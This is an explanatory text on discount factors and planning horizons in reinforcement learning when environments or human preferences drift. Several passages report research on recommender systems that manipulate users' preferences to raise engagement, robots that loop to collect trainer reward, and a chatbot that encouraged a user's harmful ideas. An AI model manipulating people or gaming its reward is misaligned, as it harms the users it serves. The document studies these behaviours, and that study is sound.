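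Garivier and Moulines use a simulation of 10,000 rounds to illustrate the need to forget. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout. Arm 3 gives the same reward with probability 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability is 0.9. Standard UCB, which keeps all its data, quickly detects that arm 3 has improved but takes a very long time to abandon it afterwards. An agent with 2,000 observations of arm 3 from the good period would need another 8,000 at the lower probability before the arm's average reward fell to 0.5. The two versions of UCB that forget old data return to arm 1 much sooner.

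Forgetting increases regret if nothing changes, because the agent keeps retesting arms it has already ruled out. Garivier and Moulines prove that some extra regret is unavoidable for any agent that also adapts well to changes. Roughly, an agent's regret in a fixed environment, multiplied by its regret when a neglected arm becomes the best for a while, is at least proportional to T, so no agent can keep both below order √T. Standard UCB, for example, has regret of order ln T in a fixed environment, so its regret can reach order T/ln T in a changing one.

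Garivier and Moulines show that their rules come within logarithmic factors of this limit, but their analysis holds the differences between arms fixed as the run gets longer. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that, in the worst case over all differences, no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth of regret with T, even if the environment changes at most once.

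An agent can also restart, discarding all its data at fixed intervals. If it divides a run into 50 intervals and the environment changes five times, at least 45 intervals contain no change. In those intervals, any method designed for a fixed environment works as usual, but the agent has to relearn from scratch in every interval. For MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, Touati and Vincent note that restarts and exponential forgetting have the same regret guarantee.

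### Why old data are more dangerous when actions have lasting effects

In a full MDP, the agent also has to learn transition probabilities, and pooling data from different times can produce a model that was never true. Cheung and colleagues give an example that amounts to two rooms joined by a red door and a blue door. Exactly one door is unlocked at any time, so the agent can always change rooms in one step. The unlocked door changes every 100 steps.

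Suppose the agent almost always tries the locked door. It changes rooms only twice in 400 steps, each time just after a switch. In the first room, it tries the red door 101 times and gets through once, and tries the blue door 99 times without success. In a model built from these data, leaving the room takes about 101 attempts, even though the environment changed only three times and the agent recorded everything correctly.

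This matters because the regret bound depends on the diameter, which is the longest expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another. The true diameter here is 1, but in the pooled model it grows in proportion to the window. For the coffee cart, where customers build up slowly, the diameter is about twenty days. If a machine can break beyond repair, the diameter is infinite and the theory doesn't apply.

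Cheung and colleagues' algorithm uses the last W steps to estimate the reward and transition probabilities for every state-action pair. It surrounds each estimate with a confidence set, a range of values consistent with the data. It then finds the model within these sets whose best policy earns the highest average reward, and follows that policy. It recomputes the policy at least every W steps, and sooner if the amount of data on any state-action pair doubles.

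To prevent the problem with the doors, the algorithm widens the confidence sets for transition probabilities by an amount η. The agent can then consider models in which a door opens more often than the pooled data suggest. The widened sets can still exclude the true probabilities, but only if the environment has used up a substantial part of its variation budget, so this can't happen often. A larger η makes such failures rarer but makes the agent too optimistic at every step.

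The budget now covers changes in both rewards and transition probabilities. With S states, A actions per state, diameter at most D and the best W and η, the dynamic regret is at most of order

D(B+1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

ignoring logarithms. The comparison is with the best long-run average reward in each snapshot, summed over the run. The best achievable total can exceed this sum by an amount that grows only as √T for a fixed budget.

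The guarantee is weak for runs of ordinary length. With 10 states, 2 actions, a million steps and a budget of 3, the recommended window is about 9,800 steps. The bound above is then about 294,000 times the diameter, so at a diameter of 4 it exceeds the largest possible loss. If the environment drifts at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to T, and the bound on loss per step does not shrink as the run gets longer.

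### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The recommended W and η depend on the variation budget B, which designers rarely know. If they set W and η without it, the bound grows in proportion to B+1 instead of the fourth root of B+1, so it guarantees nothing once B reaches about T^(1/4).

Cheung and colleagues therefore use a second learner to choose W and η. They divide the run into blocks of equal length and treat each pair of values as an arm of a bandit. At the start of each block, the second learner picks a pair and restarts the main algorithm with it. At the end, it judges the pair by the block's total reward. Earlier choices affect the state in which a block starts, so the second learner uses a bandit method that works even when rewards depend on its past choices. The resulting regret bound grows at the same rate as the bound for a known budget.

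This arrangement tunes the agent's memory but doesn't predict how the environment will change, so the agent always plans with a model of the recent past.

### Extrapolating a trend

In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues forecast how well a policy will perform without modelling the environment. Their method estimates how the policy would have done in each past episode, by reweighting the recorded rewards according to how much more or less likely it was to take the recorded actions than the policy that took them. It then fits a curve to these estimates over time, extends the curve to future episodes and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast performance.

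Suppose one policy earned 100 in each of five past episodes and another earned 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. A straight line through the second series gives a forecast of 105 for the sixth episode, so the agent should choose the second policy, although it earned less than the first every time. The forecast is a weighted sum of the five results, with weights −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from oldest to newest. A forgetting window cannot produce this choice, because it gives past results weights of zero or more.

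The negative weights also amplify noise. If each result has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is 0.45 for the average of five results, 1.05 for the forecast of the next episode, and 3.8 for the forecast ten episodes ahead. Extrapolating therefore removes the staleness that forgetting leaves, but makes the estimate noisier.

Chandak and colleagues tested the forecasting method on a simulated recommender system with seasonal tastes, a task with a moving goal, and insulin dosing for a simulated patient whose sensitivity to insulin changes. They compared it with a learner that used only current data and one that weighted all past data equally. On the first two tasks, both alternatives deteriorated quickly as change got faster, while the forecasting method held up better. On the insulin task, only a version that reduces noise by giving relevant episodes more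 weight did well. These are the best results from 2,000 combinations of settings per algorithm. The forecasting method was sensitive to the setting that controls exploration, so an untuned version could do much worse.

The method assumes that change is smooth and not caused by the agent's actions, so it can't predict an office block closing on a Friday or a rival cart reacting to the program's moves. It also treats the environment as fixed within each episode, so for a cart that operates in one endless episode, forecasting the next episode's performance doesn't correct the errors in a snapshot plan.

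*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead forecasts the MDP and then finds a good policy for the forecast MDP. This requires the agent to observe, with some noise, a parameter that fully describes the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) splits recorded data into eight periods, assumes that nothing changes within a period, and applies Chandak and colleagues' method.

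### When can later information no longer change the decision?

In operations research, a forecast horizon is a date beyond which information about the future cannot change today's best decision. The planner still values rewards after that date but doesn't need to forecast them.

Suppose the operator of an empty battery can charge it fully within an hour. Electricity costs 40 a unit now, and each cycle of charging and discharging causes wear worth 8. If the price rises above 48 before it falls below 40, the operator should charge now, because selling at that point makes a profit and leaves the battery empty again. If the price falls below 40 first, waiting is better. So if the forecast for the next three hours is 45, 43 and 52, the operator should charge now, whatever happens to prices after that.

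Whether the operator should charge can depend on how large the forecast errors are. If each predicted price could be off by up to 3, the third price would still be at least 49, and the operator should charge. If each could be off by up to 5, the price might fall to 38 in the second hour. The right decision would then be uncertain, and looking further ahead wouldn't change that.

The discount factor affects how much forecasting a decision needs. Suppose the cart's owner must choose a permanent pitch, knows the takings for the next N days, and knows only that they will be between 0 and 120 a day after that. At γ = 0.99, the owner can be sure that moving is better if N is at least 273, while at γ = 0.9, the owner can be sure that staying is better if N is at least 14. A shorter horizon reduces the forecasting needed, but here it also reverses the decision. An owner whose actual discount factor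 is 0.99 can't use the 14-day forecast to make the choice.

### Acting on an old model

Planners often use a rolling horizon, planning a fixed number of steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again with new information. *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (Musavi and Ornik, 2026) studies what happens when new information arrives only occasionally, as it might for a robot with limited power or bandwidth. Between updates, the agent keeps using its last policy and the last state it observed.

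The bound divides the loss incurred between updates into the error already present at the last update, the effect of drift since then, and the effect of acting on an old state. The main contribution from the gaps between updates grows in proportion to their length and the drift rate. Mixing reduces this contribution because the effects of a mistake fade.

Mixing also limits the harm from a short planning horizon. Suppose that after five steps, the state distributions under the agent's policy and the best policy overlap by at least half, whatever state each starts from. Cutting plans off after 21 steps then raises the bound at each step by at most a sixteenth of the largest difference in value between states.

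The guarantee requires the two distributions to overlap, which they never do if the program leaves the cart at the old pitch while the best policy keeps it at the new one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of lasting mistake that a short horizon is most likely to cause. Musavi and Ornik's results are also purely theoretical, and the agent has to know limits on the drift in advance.

### Planning for the worst drift

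An agent that can't predict the direction of drift may still know the maximum speed of that drift. Lecarpentier and Rachelson use this limit in a tree search that treats the environment as an opponent. The search assumes that the agent takes the highest-value action on each of its turns, and that the environment responds with the least favourable rewards and transition probabilities that drift could have produced by then.

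Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0.8 in the snapshot, and drift can shift at most 0.1 of the probability per step to a hole worth −1. Three steps ahead, the search assigns the hole a probability of 0.3, so it values the outcome at 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26. This reduction can grow with depth, but unlike the reduction from a lower γ, it depends on how bad the alternative outcomes are.

To keep the calculation manageable, the search limits only how far each future model can be from the present snapshot. The worst-case models at steps three and four can therefore depart from the snapshot in different directions, even if the environment couldn't change that much in one step.

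Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested this search in their two-bridge world. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives a reward of −1. As a bridge gets slippery, the chance of slipping to either side rises to as much as 0.45. The snapshot planner always takes the shorter route, on the right, while the worst-case planner always goes left because the shorter route is riskier if slips become common.

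Snapshot planning therefore does better if only the left bridge gets slippery, and worst-case planning does better if only the right one does. The worst-case planner's results varied less across the different kinds of drift, and it always had the highest average over the worst 5 per cent of runs. On this measure it even beat a planner given the future changes in advance, because that planner maximised the average over all runs. However, the computation worst-case planning needs grows exponentially with search depth. Even these tiny problems, with a search depth of six, needed up to about 90 million simulated transitions for 96 episodes.

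In one common kind of drift, all rewards can change at the same maximum rate. Worst-case planning then subtracts the same amount from every reward at a given date. Unless actions affect when the task ends, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent makes the same choice as a snapshot planner.

### When is a shorter horizon still useful?

Forgetting old data can fully replace a shorter horizon in a bandit, because future rewards don't depend on today's action. When actions have lasting effects, forgetting removes the error from old data but not the error from assuming the environment will stay as it is. It can also strengthen the case for a shorter horizon, because it leaves fewer usable samples, and the bound by Jiang and colleagues supports shorter planning horizons when samples are scarce.

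Forecasting is a better replacement if it stays accurate until the decision is settled. Worst-case planning can replace a shorter horizon when the main danger is an irreversible accident and the drift rate is known. The table applies the methods to the original choice between the cart's pitches, where customers build up over twenty days. Every program receives the current takings as input, and the first three plan with γ = 0.99. The worst-case program allows takings at either pitch to drift by 0.12 a day.

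| What happens at the new pitch | Better choice at 0.99 | Recent data only | Trend forecast | Worst-case drift | Planning with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Move | Move | Move | Move | Stay |
| Takings fall by 0.12 a day | Stay | Move | Stay | Move | Stay |
| The offices close without warning on day 40 | Stay | Move | Move | Move | Stay |

The short-horizon program is right in two of the three cases, but only because it always stays. Only the trend forecast responds to the gradual decline, and no method detects the closure in advance. If the designer can estimate the chance of a closure, the model should include it as a hazard that affects only the new pitch. Assuming the old customers would come back, staying is better once that chance exceeds about 1 per cent a day, and the program can keep a γ of 0.99 for everything else.

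## What changes when preferences drift rather than dynamics?

When dynamics drift, the agent has a fact about the future to predict. But when preferences drift, the agent can predict the future perfectly and still not know what to do, because someone has to decide whether today's or tomorrow's preferences count. For example, a plan that ignores the fact that a street is going to empty will earn less money, no matter who evaluates it. But if a person will love something next month that they dislike today, both judgements correctly reflect what that person wants at the time.

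### One listener and three standards

Suppose an app picks one audio series to play for Ana every evening from now on. Before she used the app, she would have rated history programmes 7 out of 10, crime shows 3 and Spanish lessons 1. The app's recommendations have since given her a taste for crime shows, and she now rates them 8, history 6 and Spanish 1.

The app can forecast her later ratings exactly. She will rate crime 8 for ten evenings and then 2, once she is tired of it. History will stay at 6. Spanish will get a 1 for twenty evenings and a 10 from then on, when she can follow a conversation. The app plans with the ratings it expects to record each evening. The table gives their discounted average, which is the return multiplied by 1−γ:

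| γ | Effective horizon | Crime | History | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 evenings | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 evenings | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 evenings | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The app plays crime if γ is below about 0.896, Spanish if γ is above about 0.971, and history in between. Which of these horizons is best depends on the standard:

- By Ana's current preferences, crime is worth 8 on every future evening, so the short horizon is best.
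- By her preferences at the time of each reward, with an evaluation discount of 0.99, Spanish is best, and the app needs the long horizon to choose it.
- By her preferences before the app influenced her, history is best, and only the middle horizon leads to it.

The horizon matters here only because the app plans with the ratings Ana will give on each future evening. If the designer chose to have it judge every evening by today's preferences instead, it would choose crime at every γ. However, if the app replans every evening using her preferences at that time, it will abandon crime after ten evenings, so the plan is not time-consistent.

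### Drift from outside and drift the agent causes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a learning system causes in its own data. Some of these changes are unobjectionable, as when a collision alarm works well and drivers who hear it crash less often. But a news recommender can raise its accuracy score either by predicting clicks better or by making its readers more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

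If Ana is about to move to Madrid, she will come to value Spanish whatever the app plays, so starting the lessons early looks like help. If she would come to value it only because of the lessons, the app has created the preference that later justifies its choice. Her future ratings of the lessons could be the same in both cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with two stories that have the same mathematical structure. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of it afterwards. In the other, a fitness app nudges a tired user into becoming energetic. Most readers will judge the two differently, so the numbers alone can't determine which standard is right.

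### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic-reward MDP, adds a set of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state θ includes anything about a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s,a,s′). The transition probabilities

T(s′,θ′ | s,θ,a)

give the chance of both the next outside state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

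Adding θ to the state, like adding the date, makes the transitions stationary. But the designer still needs a single reward for a step that the person would rate −100 under one θ and 100 under another. The obvious choice is to use the rating under the θ the person has at that step, which means adopting the second of the three standards above.

A policy influences the person if it changes how likely each sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … is, compared with a policy that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. Both definitions depend on what "doing nothing" means, which is awkward to define for a recommender that always has to show something.

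Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several small examples. In one, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could push him into it, but he would then hate the life. In a third, clickbait gets a high rating at once but makes a reader distrust later recommendations.

| Whose verdict counts | Turns Bob into a believer? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Uses clickbait? |
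|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the time of each reward | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| The person at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| The person at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person at the time, with influence forbidden | No | No | No |
| The person now, with a horizon of one step | No | Yes | Yes |
| One cognitive state chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
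| Every reachable cognitive state must agree | No | No | No |

A system that serves someone's initial preferences may still change that person. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so a system that follows his wish turns him into someone who regrets it. The same standard can also trap people. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and bring him back if he loses interest.

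Only two of the objectives avoid all three bad outcomes. One forbids any influence. The other, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged from every reachable cognitive state. Under both objectives, the fitness app would also leave its tired user alone, and in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy they allow.

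Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose to limit it. They sketch a system that maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. One constraint is that the person, looking back with their final preferences, should not reject what happened. Bob the believer would easily pass this test, so it isn't enough alone. Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, including a cap on the total conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. This total weights later conflict with a γ that someone again has to choose.

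### Does a shorter horizon remove the incentive to influence people?

A shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. Some earlier researchers wanted systems to stay short-sighted, while others had examples in which even a one-step horizon led to influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training counts only five steps. It also gives influence time to increase the total reward. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he rates it −100. Once he believes, he rates each one 100, so his ratings add up to zero after two steps and 100 after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic problems with two cognitive states, where the person can't return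 to the first after entering the second. If the person's average long-run rating is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent that maximises the ratings given at each step will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

But a longer horizon can also account for harms that a short one leaves out. An agent that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, longer horizons could also make slower strategies worthwhile for the agent, such as encouraging addictive use.

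The three effects can combine so that influence pays only at intermediate horizons. In one example, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. The totals are:

| Steps counted | No influence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive to influence preferences. This depends on a hard cut-off, after which losses don't count. With the same rewards and an infinite discounted sum, influencing preferences gives a lower return than leaving them alone at every γ. The gap is smallest at a γ of about 0.8, where it is still 7.

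### An agent with γ = 0 can still act for the future

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent can cooperate or defect at every step. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should ignore the later gain and always defect.

Ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0 still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the five runs shown. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the reward of 1 for having cooperated on the previous step. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for steady defection. The algorithm credited this difference to the current action, although the previous action had produced it.

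Adding an outer layer of training can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner had γ = 0, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

The proposed remedy is to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions goes to another. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic. There, population-based training made readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster and further, though only among learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. The simulation had such shifts built in, so it can't show how common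 they are on real platforms.

*MONA* (2025) proposes training agents on a short horizon while an overseer with a longer view approves or disapproves of their actions. It treats the choice of horizon as a tradeoff between safety and performance. It doesn't guarantee that a short horizon prevents harmful long-term strategies, because an agent might find one by luck, but it considers this highly unlikely in practice, since strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find without planning for them.

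### Evidence from recommender systems

The clearest numbers on how the standard changes the best horizon come from a simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave simulated users preferences that drift towards whatever they expect the system to offer. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer run. A third also looked far ahead, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement as judged by the users' initial preferences and by their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows average total engagement over 1,000 simulated users:

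| Judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender did better than the alternatives when judged by users' preferences at the time, but worse by the other two standards. It drove users towards one region of the preference space, where their choices were easier to predict. The short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less. The changed objective did far better than the short horizon by both of the standards that the short horizon was meant to protect, and reduced engagement only slightly. Results were similar when the recommender was trained on a model of users learned from past clicks. However, Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a long-horizon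 agent would manipulate preferences, and they note that real settings may not reward manipulation.

Deployed systems tend to look ahead over hours. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reinforcement learning recommender at YouTube counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, and the reported changes improved watch time by less than 1 per cent. A platform can also keep a short horizon and reward early signs of later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring in depth were good predictors of whether users came back, while a high volume of shallow browsing was often a misleading signal. Users with longer sessions also came back a few hours sooner. These are correlations, though, and users who return often are not necessarily better off.

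### Teaching an agent with live human reward

In the experiments so far, a program supplied the rewards. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people supply them live. They had noticed that designers use unusually low discount factors for human rewards, often between 0 and 0.9, and wanted to know why this worked.

In an experiment by Knox and Stone, volunteers recruited online taught a simulated robot to reach water 19 moves away in a grid of 30 cells, pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The robot built a model of the trainer's rewards and used it to plan with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Each trainer worked with one γ until the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After Knox and Stone removed unusable sessions, each group had seven to ten trainers.

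The robot did worse as γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at 0.9 or 1, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Higher γ hurt because people like to encourage, and two-thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment. The robot could therefore earn a positive total by walking in a circle, and the reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one such circle. At γ = 0.99, a circle that earns 0.5 per step is worth 50, whereas reaching the water ended the episode and stopped all further reward.

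Knox and Stone then changed only what happened when the robot reached the water. It now went back to the start and kept earning rewards, which had previously stopped on arrival. With 20 to 23 trainers per group, success no longer differed significantly between the values of γ below 1, and average success was highest at 0.99.

A long horizon also helped when the environment changed after training. Knox and Stone blocked the robot's usual path near the water and gave it no new feedback. Among robots that had learned the task, 9 of 19 found another way at γ = 0.99, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. Besides learning which moves its trainer likes, as it does at γ = 0, a robot at γ = 0.99 can learn that the trainer wants it at the water, which remains true when the route changes.

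These gains required good planning. When the robot updated its values mainly for cells near its current position, as many algorithms do in larger problems, it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, instead of 93. In a later experiment from *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), agents that had first learned a reward function from demonstrations needed fewer episodes as γ rose from 0 to 0.99.

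Knox and Stone assume that a trainer's standards change during a session, and their robot gives recent feedback more weight, but they did not measure how far the human reward drifted. The trainers' goal stayed the same, and a session lasted six minutes at most. Drift also can't explain why long horizons failed, because they failed even when the reward was fixed. In a separate test, Knox and Stone had an algorithm learn from frozen reward models, taken from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did.

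The experiments do contain a small case of influence in the other direction, in which the designer's choice of γ changed the reward signal the robot was learning from. Trainers whose robots had a high γ gave less praise, and at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

### Should an agent leave later judgements for later?

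Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. An assistant with a short horizon orders the food. One can defend this as respect, because Alice knows more about her life now than she did when she made the rule, and an assistant that doesn't plan for her future tastes has less reason to shape them. It can also wait and ask her what she wants next year instead of guessing now.

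The same behaviour could equally be a failure to help, because Alice made the rule expecting moments like this one and may regret the meal tomorrow. *Position* (2026) criticises language models on similar grounds. Developers train them on people's choices between two responses within a single session, which favours responses that feel supportive at the time, even if they lead to worse outcomes later. The paper cites a widely reported case in which a chatbot kept encouraging a user's speculative ideas for days while his sleep and eating deteriorated.

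Waiting to ask also works only if the options are still available. If the app plans with γ = 0.8, it will never start the Spanish lessons. When Ana decides that she wants to speak Spanish, the app can respond immediately, but she will still have twenty dull evenings of lessons ahead of her. The designer can estimate the hazard that Ana might die or leave the app, and discount future rewards to account for it. But discounting them because her preferences will have changed gives her later self less weight than her present one, and she may not have agreed to that.

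## Can an agent learn its own horizon?

An agent can learn γ from experience, but only if values of γ are compared by some measure other than the agent's own discounted return. Several such agents have beaten agents with a fixed γ. Most of the tests used an environment that stayed the same or gave the agent a signal when it changed, so they are weak evidence about how these agents handle drift.

### Why the discounted return can't choose γ

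The discount factor is part of the definition of the return, so changing γ changes the scale on which the agent measures success. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the value of the coffee cart's steady income by ten, even though the cart sells no more coffee. An agent that chose γ to maximize its return would always raise it if rewards were positive, and would set it to 0 if every reward were a penalty.

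Multiplying the return by 1−γ removes the difference in scale, but the score is still highest for whichever γ puts the most weight on the period with the largest rewards. A single immediate reward of 300 scores 300 at γ = 0 and 3 at γ = 0.99. Choosing the γ that gives the most accurate predictions doesn't work either, because an agent with γ = 0 only has to predict the next reward.

The designer therefore has to supply a performance measure that doesn't depend on γ, such as the total undiscounted reward, the return at a fixed discount factor or the accuracy of the agent's model. A learned γ can be a better planning discount by that measure, but learning can't determine the evaluation discount, because the designer already decided it by choosing the measure.

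### Raising γ on a schedule

The simplest method raises γ during training to a final value chosen by the designer. Errors in early value estimates do less harm when the horizon is short. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule after every 250,000 steps:

1 − γ(new) = 0.98 × (1 − γ(old))

Each update lengthens the effective horizon by about 2 per cent. Since γ reaches 0.99 after 20 million steps, it must start at about 0.95, so the horizon grows from 20 steps to 100.

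This agent learned faster than one that used 0.99 throughout in four of five Atari games, and about as fast in the other. In Q\*bert, its average score after 20 million steps was 13,031 instead of 7,960. The average in Seaquest rose from 4,072 to 6,095, but only because two of the five runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored below 2,600, worse than every run with the fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues note that a low γ reduces exploration, so the agent can get stuck with a mediocre strategy. When they let γ rise beyond 0.99, the agent overestimated its values and its scores fell sharply.

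The schedule depends on training time, not on what the agent observes. If a game's rules changed after 20 million steps, γ would stay at 0.99 even if the agent's estimates had become as poor as they were at the start. François-Lavet and colleagues assume that the dynamics never change.

### Adjusting γ by its effect on performance

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust γ while it learns. The agent first updates its parameters on one batch of experience, using the current γ. It then measures the performance J′ of the updated parameters θ′ on a separate batch, using a reference discount γ′ that never changes. The chain rule shows how a slightly different γ would have affected that performance:

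dJ′/dγ = (∂J′/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

The agent moves γ a small step in the direction that improves J′ and repeats the process. The table shows median scores over 57 Atari games, as a percentage of human performance, with each game starting from a position that a human player had reached:

| | Fixed γ, or reference γ′, of 0.99 | Fixed γ, or reference γ′, of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 144% | 212% |
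| Learned γ | 233% | 268% |

Learning γ helped in both cases, but raising the fixed γ to 0.995 by hand gave about three-quarters of the improvement from learning γ with a reference of 0.99. With the starting positions used in training, learning γ scored only 276 per cent, compared with 257 per cent for a fixed γ of 0.995. The designer still has to choose γ′, and the results depend on that choice.

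Learning γ is itself a source of non-stationarity, because value estimates that were accurate for the old γ can be badly wrong for the new one. Xu and colleagues therefore give the current γ to the agent's neural networks as an input, which lets them learn values for different horizons. Without this input, the median score was 183 per cent, lower than with a fixed γ of 0.995.

This method evaluates γ on fresh data, which is an advantage in a changing environment. But Xu and colleagues count only the immediate effect of γ on the latest update, and they use stretches of 20 steps, so later rewards enter only through the agent's value estimates. The method would therefore show a benefit from a long horizon only if the cart's program already had a good estimate of what an established cart earns at the new pitch.

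### Trying several horizons

An agent can also try different discount factors and compare the total rewards they produce. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) trains a family of 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different amounts of exploration. A bandit algorithm picks one policy before each episode and afterwards records the undiscounted reward that policy earned in the game.

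Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. One of the hardest was Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run. The agent also had a new network design and trained on longer sequences, so we can't tell from its success how much the choice of γ contributed.

The bandit uses a sliding window of 160 episodes because the best policy changes as the agent learns. Badia and colleagues expect short horizons and more exploration to be most useful early in training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, also describes the choice of policy as a non-stationary bandit problem. In both cases, the agent's learning causes the non-stationarity, while the games stay the same.

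The same window could help an agent respond to an unannounced change in a game, though slowly. If the agent used all 32 policies equally often, each would get only five episodes per window. A coffee cart has no episodes at all, so the designer would have to divide its run into blocks. A cart that moved to the new pitch on the first day of a 30-day block would earn 2,400 in that block, compared with 3,000 if it had stayed at the old pitch. The move would look like a mistake even on a street that never changed, so the length of the blocks would in effect set the horizon.

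### Looking further ahead as the model improves

Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning discount rises as an agent gets more data. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, extend this to an agent that faces a series of related tasks and gets only a few samples in each. The agent's model is a weighted average of what it observed in earlier tasks and what it observes in the current one. In task t, earlier tasks get a weight of

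1 / (1 + σ²m(1 + 1/t))

where m is the number of samples per state-action pair and σ is the most that a transition probability can differ from its average over all tasks.

In an experiment with 15 random MDPs, five samples per state-action pair and an evaluation discount of 0.99, the best planning discount rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 as the agent completed more tasks, which lengthened the planning horizon from less than two steps to more than three. When the tasks had less in common, the best discount stayed near 0.5. A schedule that raised γ over time had a lower planning loss than the best single γ chosen in hindsight, but its recommended starting value came from the same kind of experiment.

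The transition probabilities here change from task to task, but the agent knows when each task begins and gets new samples of every state-action pair from a simulator. The tasks also come from a fixed distribution, so the average over earlier tasks never goes out of date. With σ = 0.01 and m = 5, the formula gives earlier tasks about 99.9 per cent of the weight, which would be dangerous if the average were drifting. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues leave that case to future work.

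In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) keep γ fixed and instead adapt the planning horizon, which is the number of steps the agent simulates with its model before it falls back on its value estimates. At each real step, the agent compares the state its model predicted with the state that followed. From these comparisons it learns, in the same way that it learns values, how much error to expect over the next few steps from each state. It gives long simulations less weight where the expected error is large.

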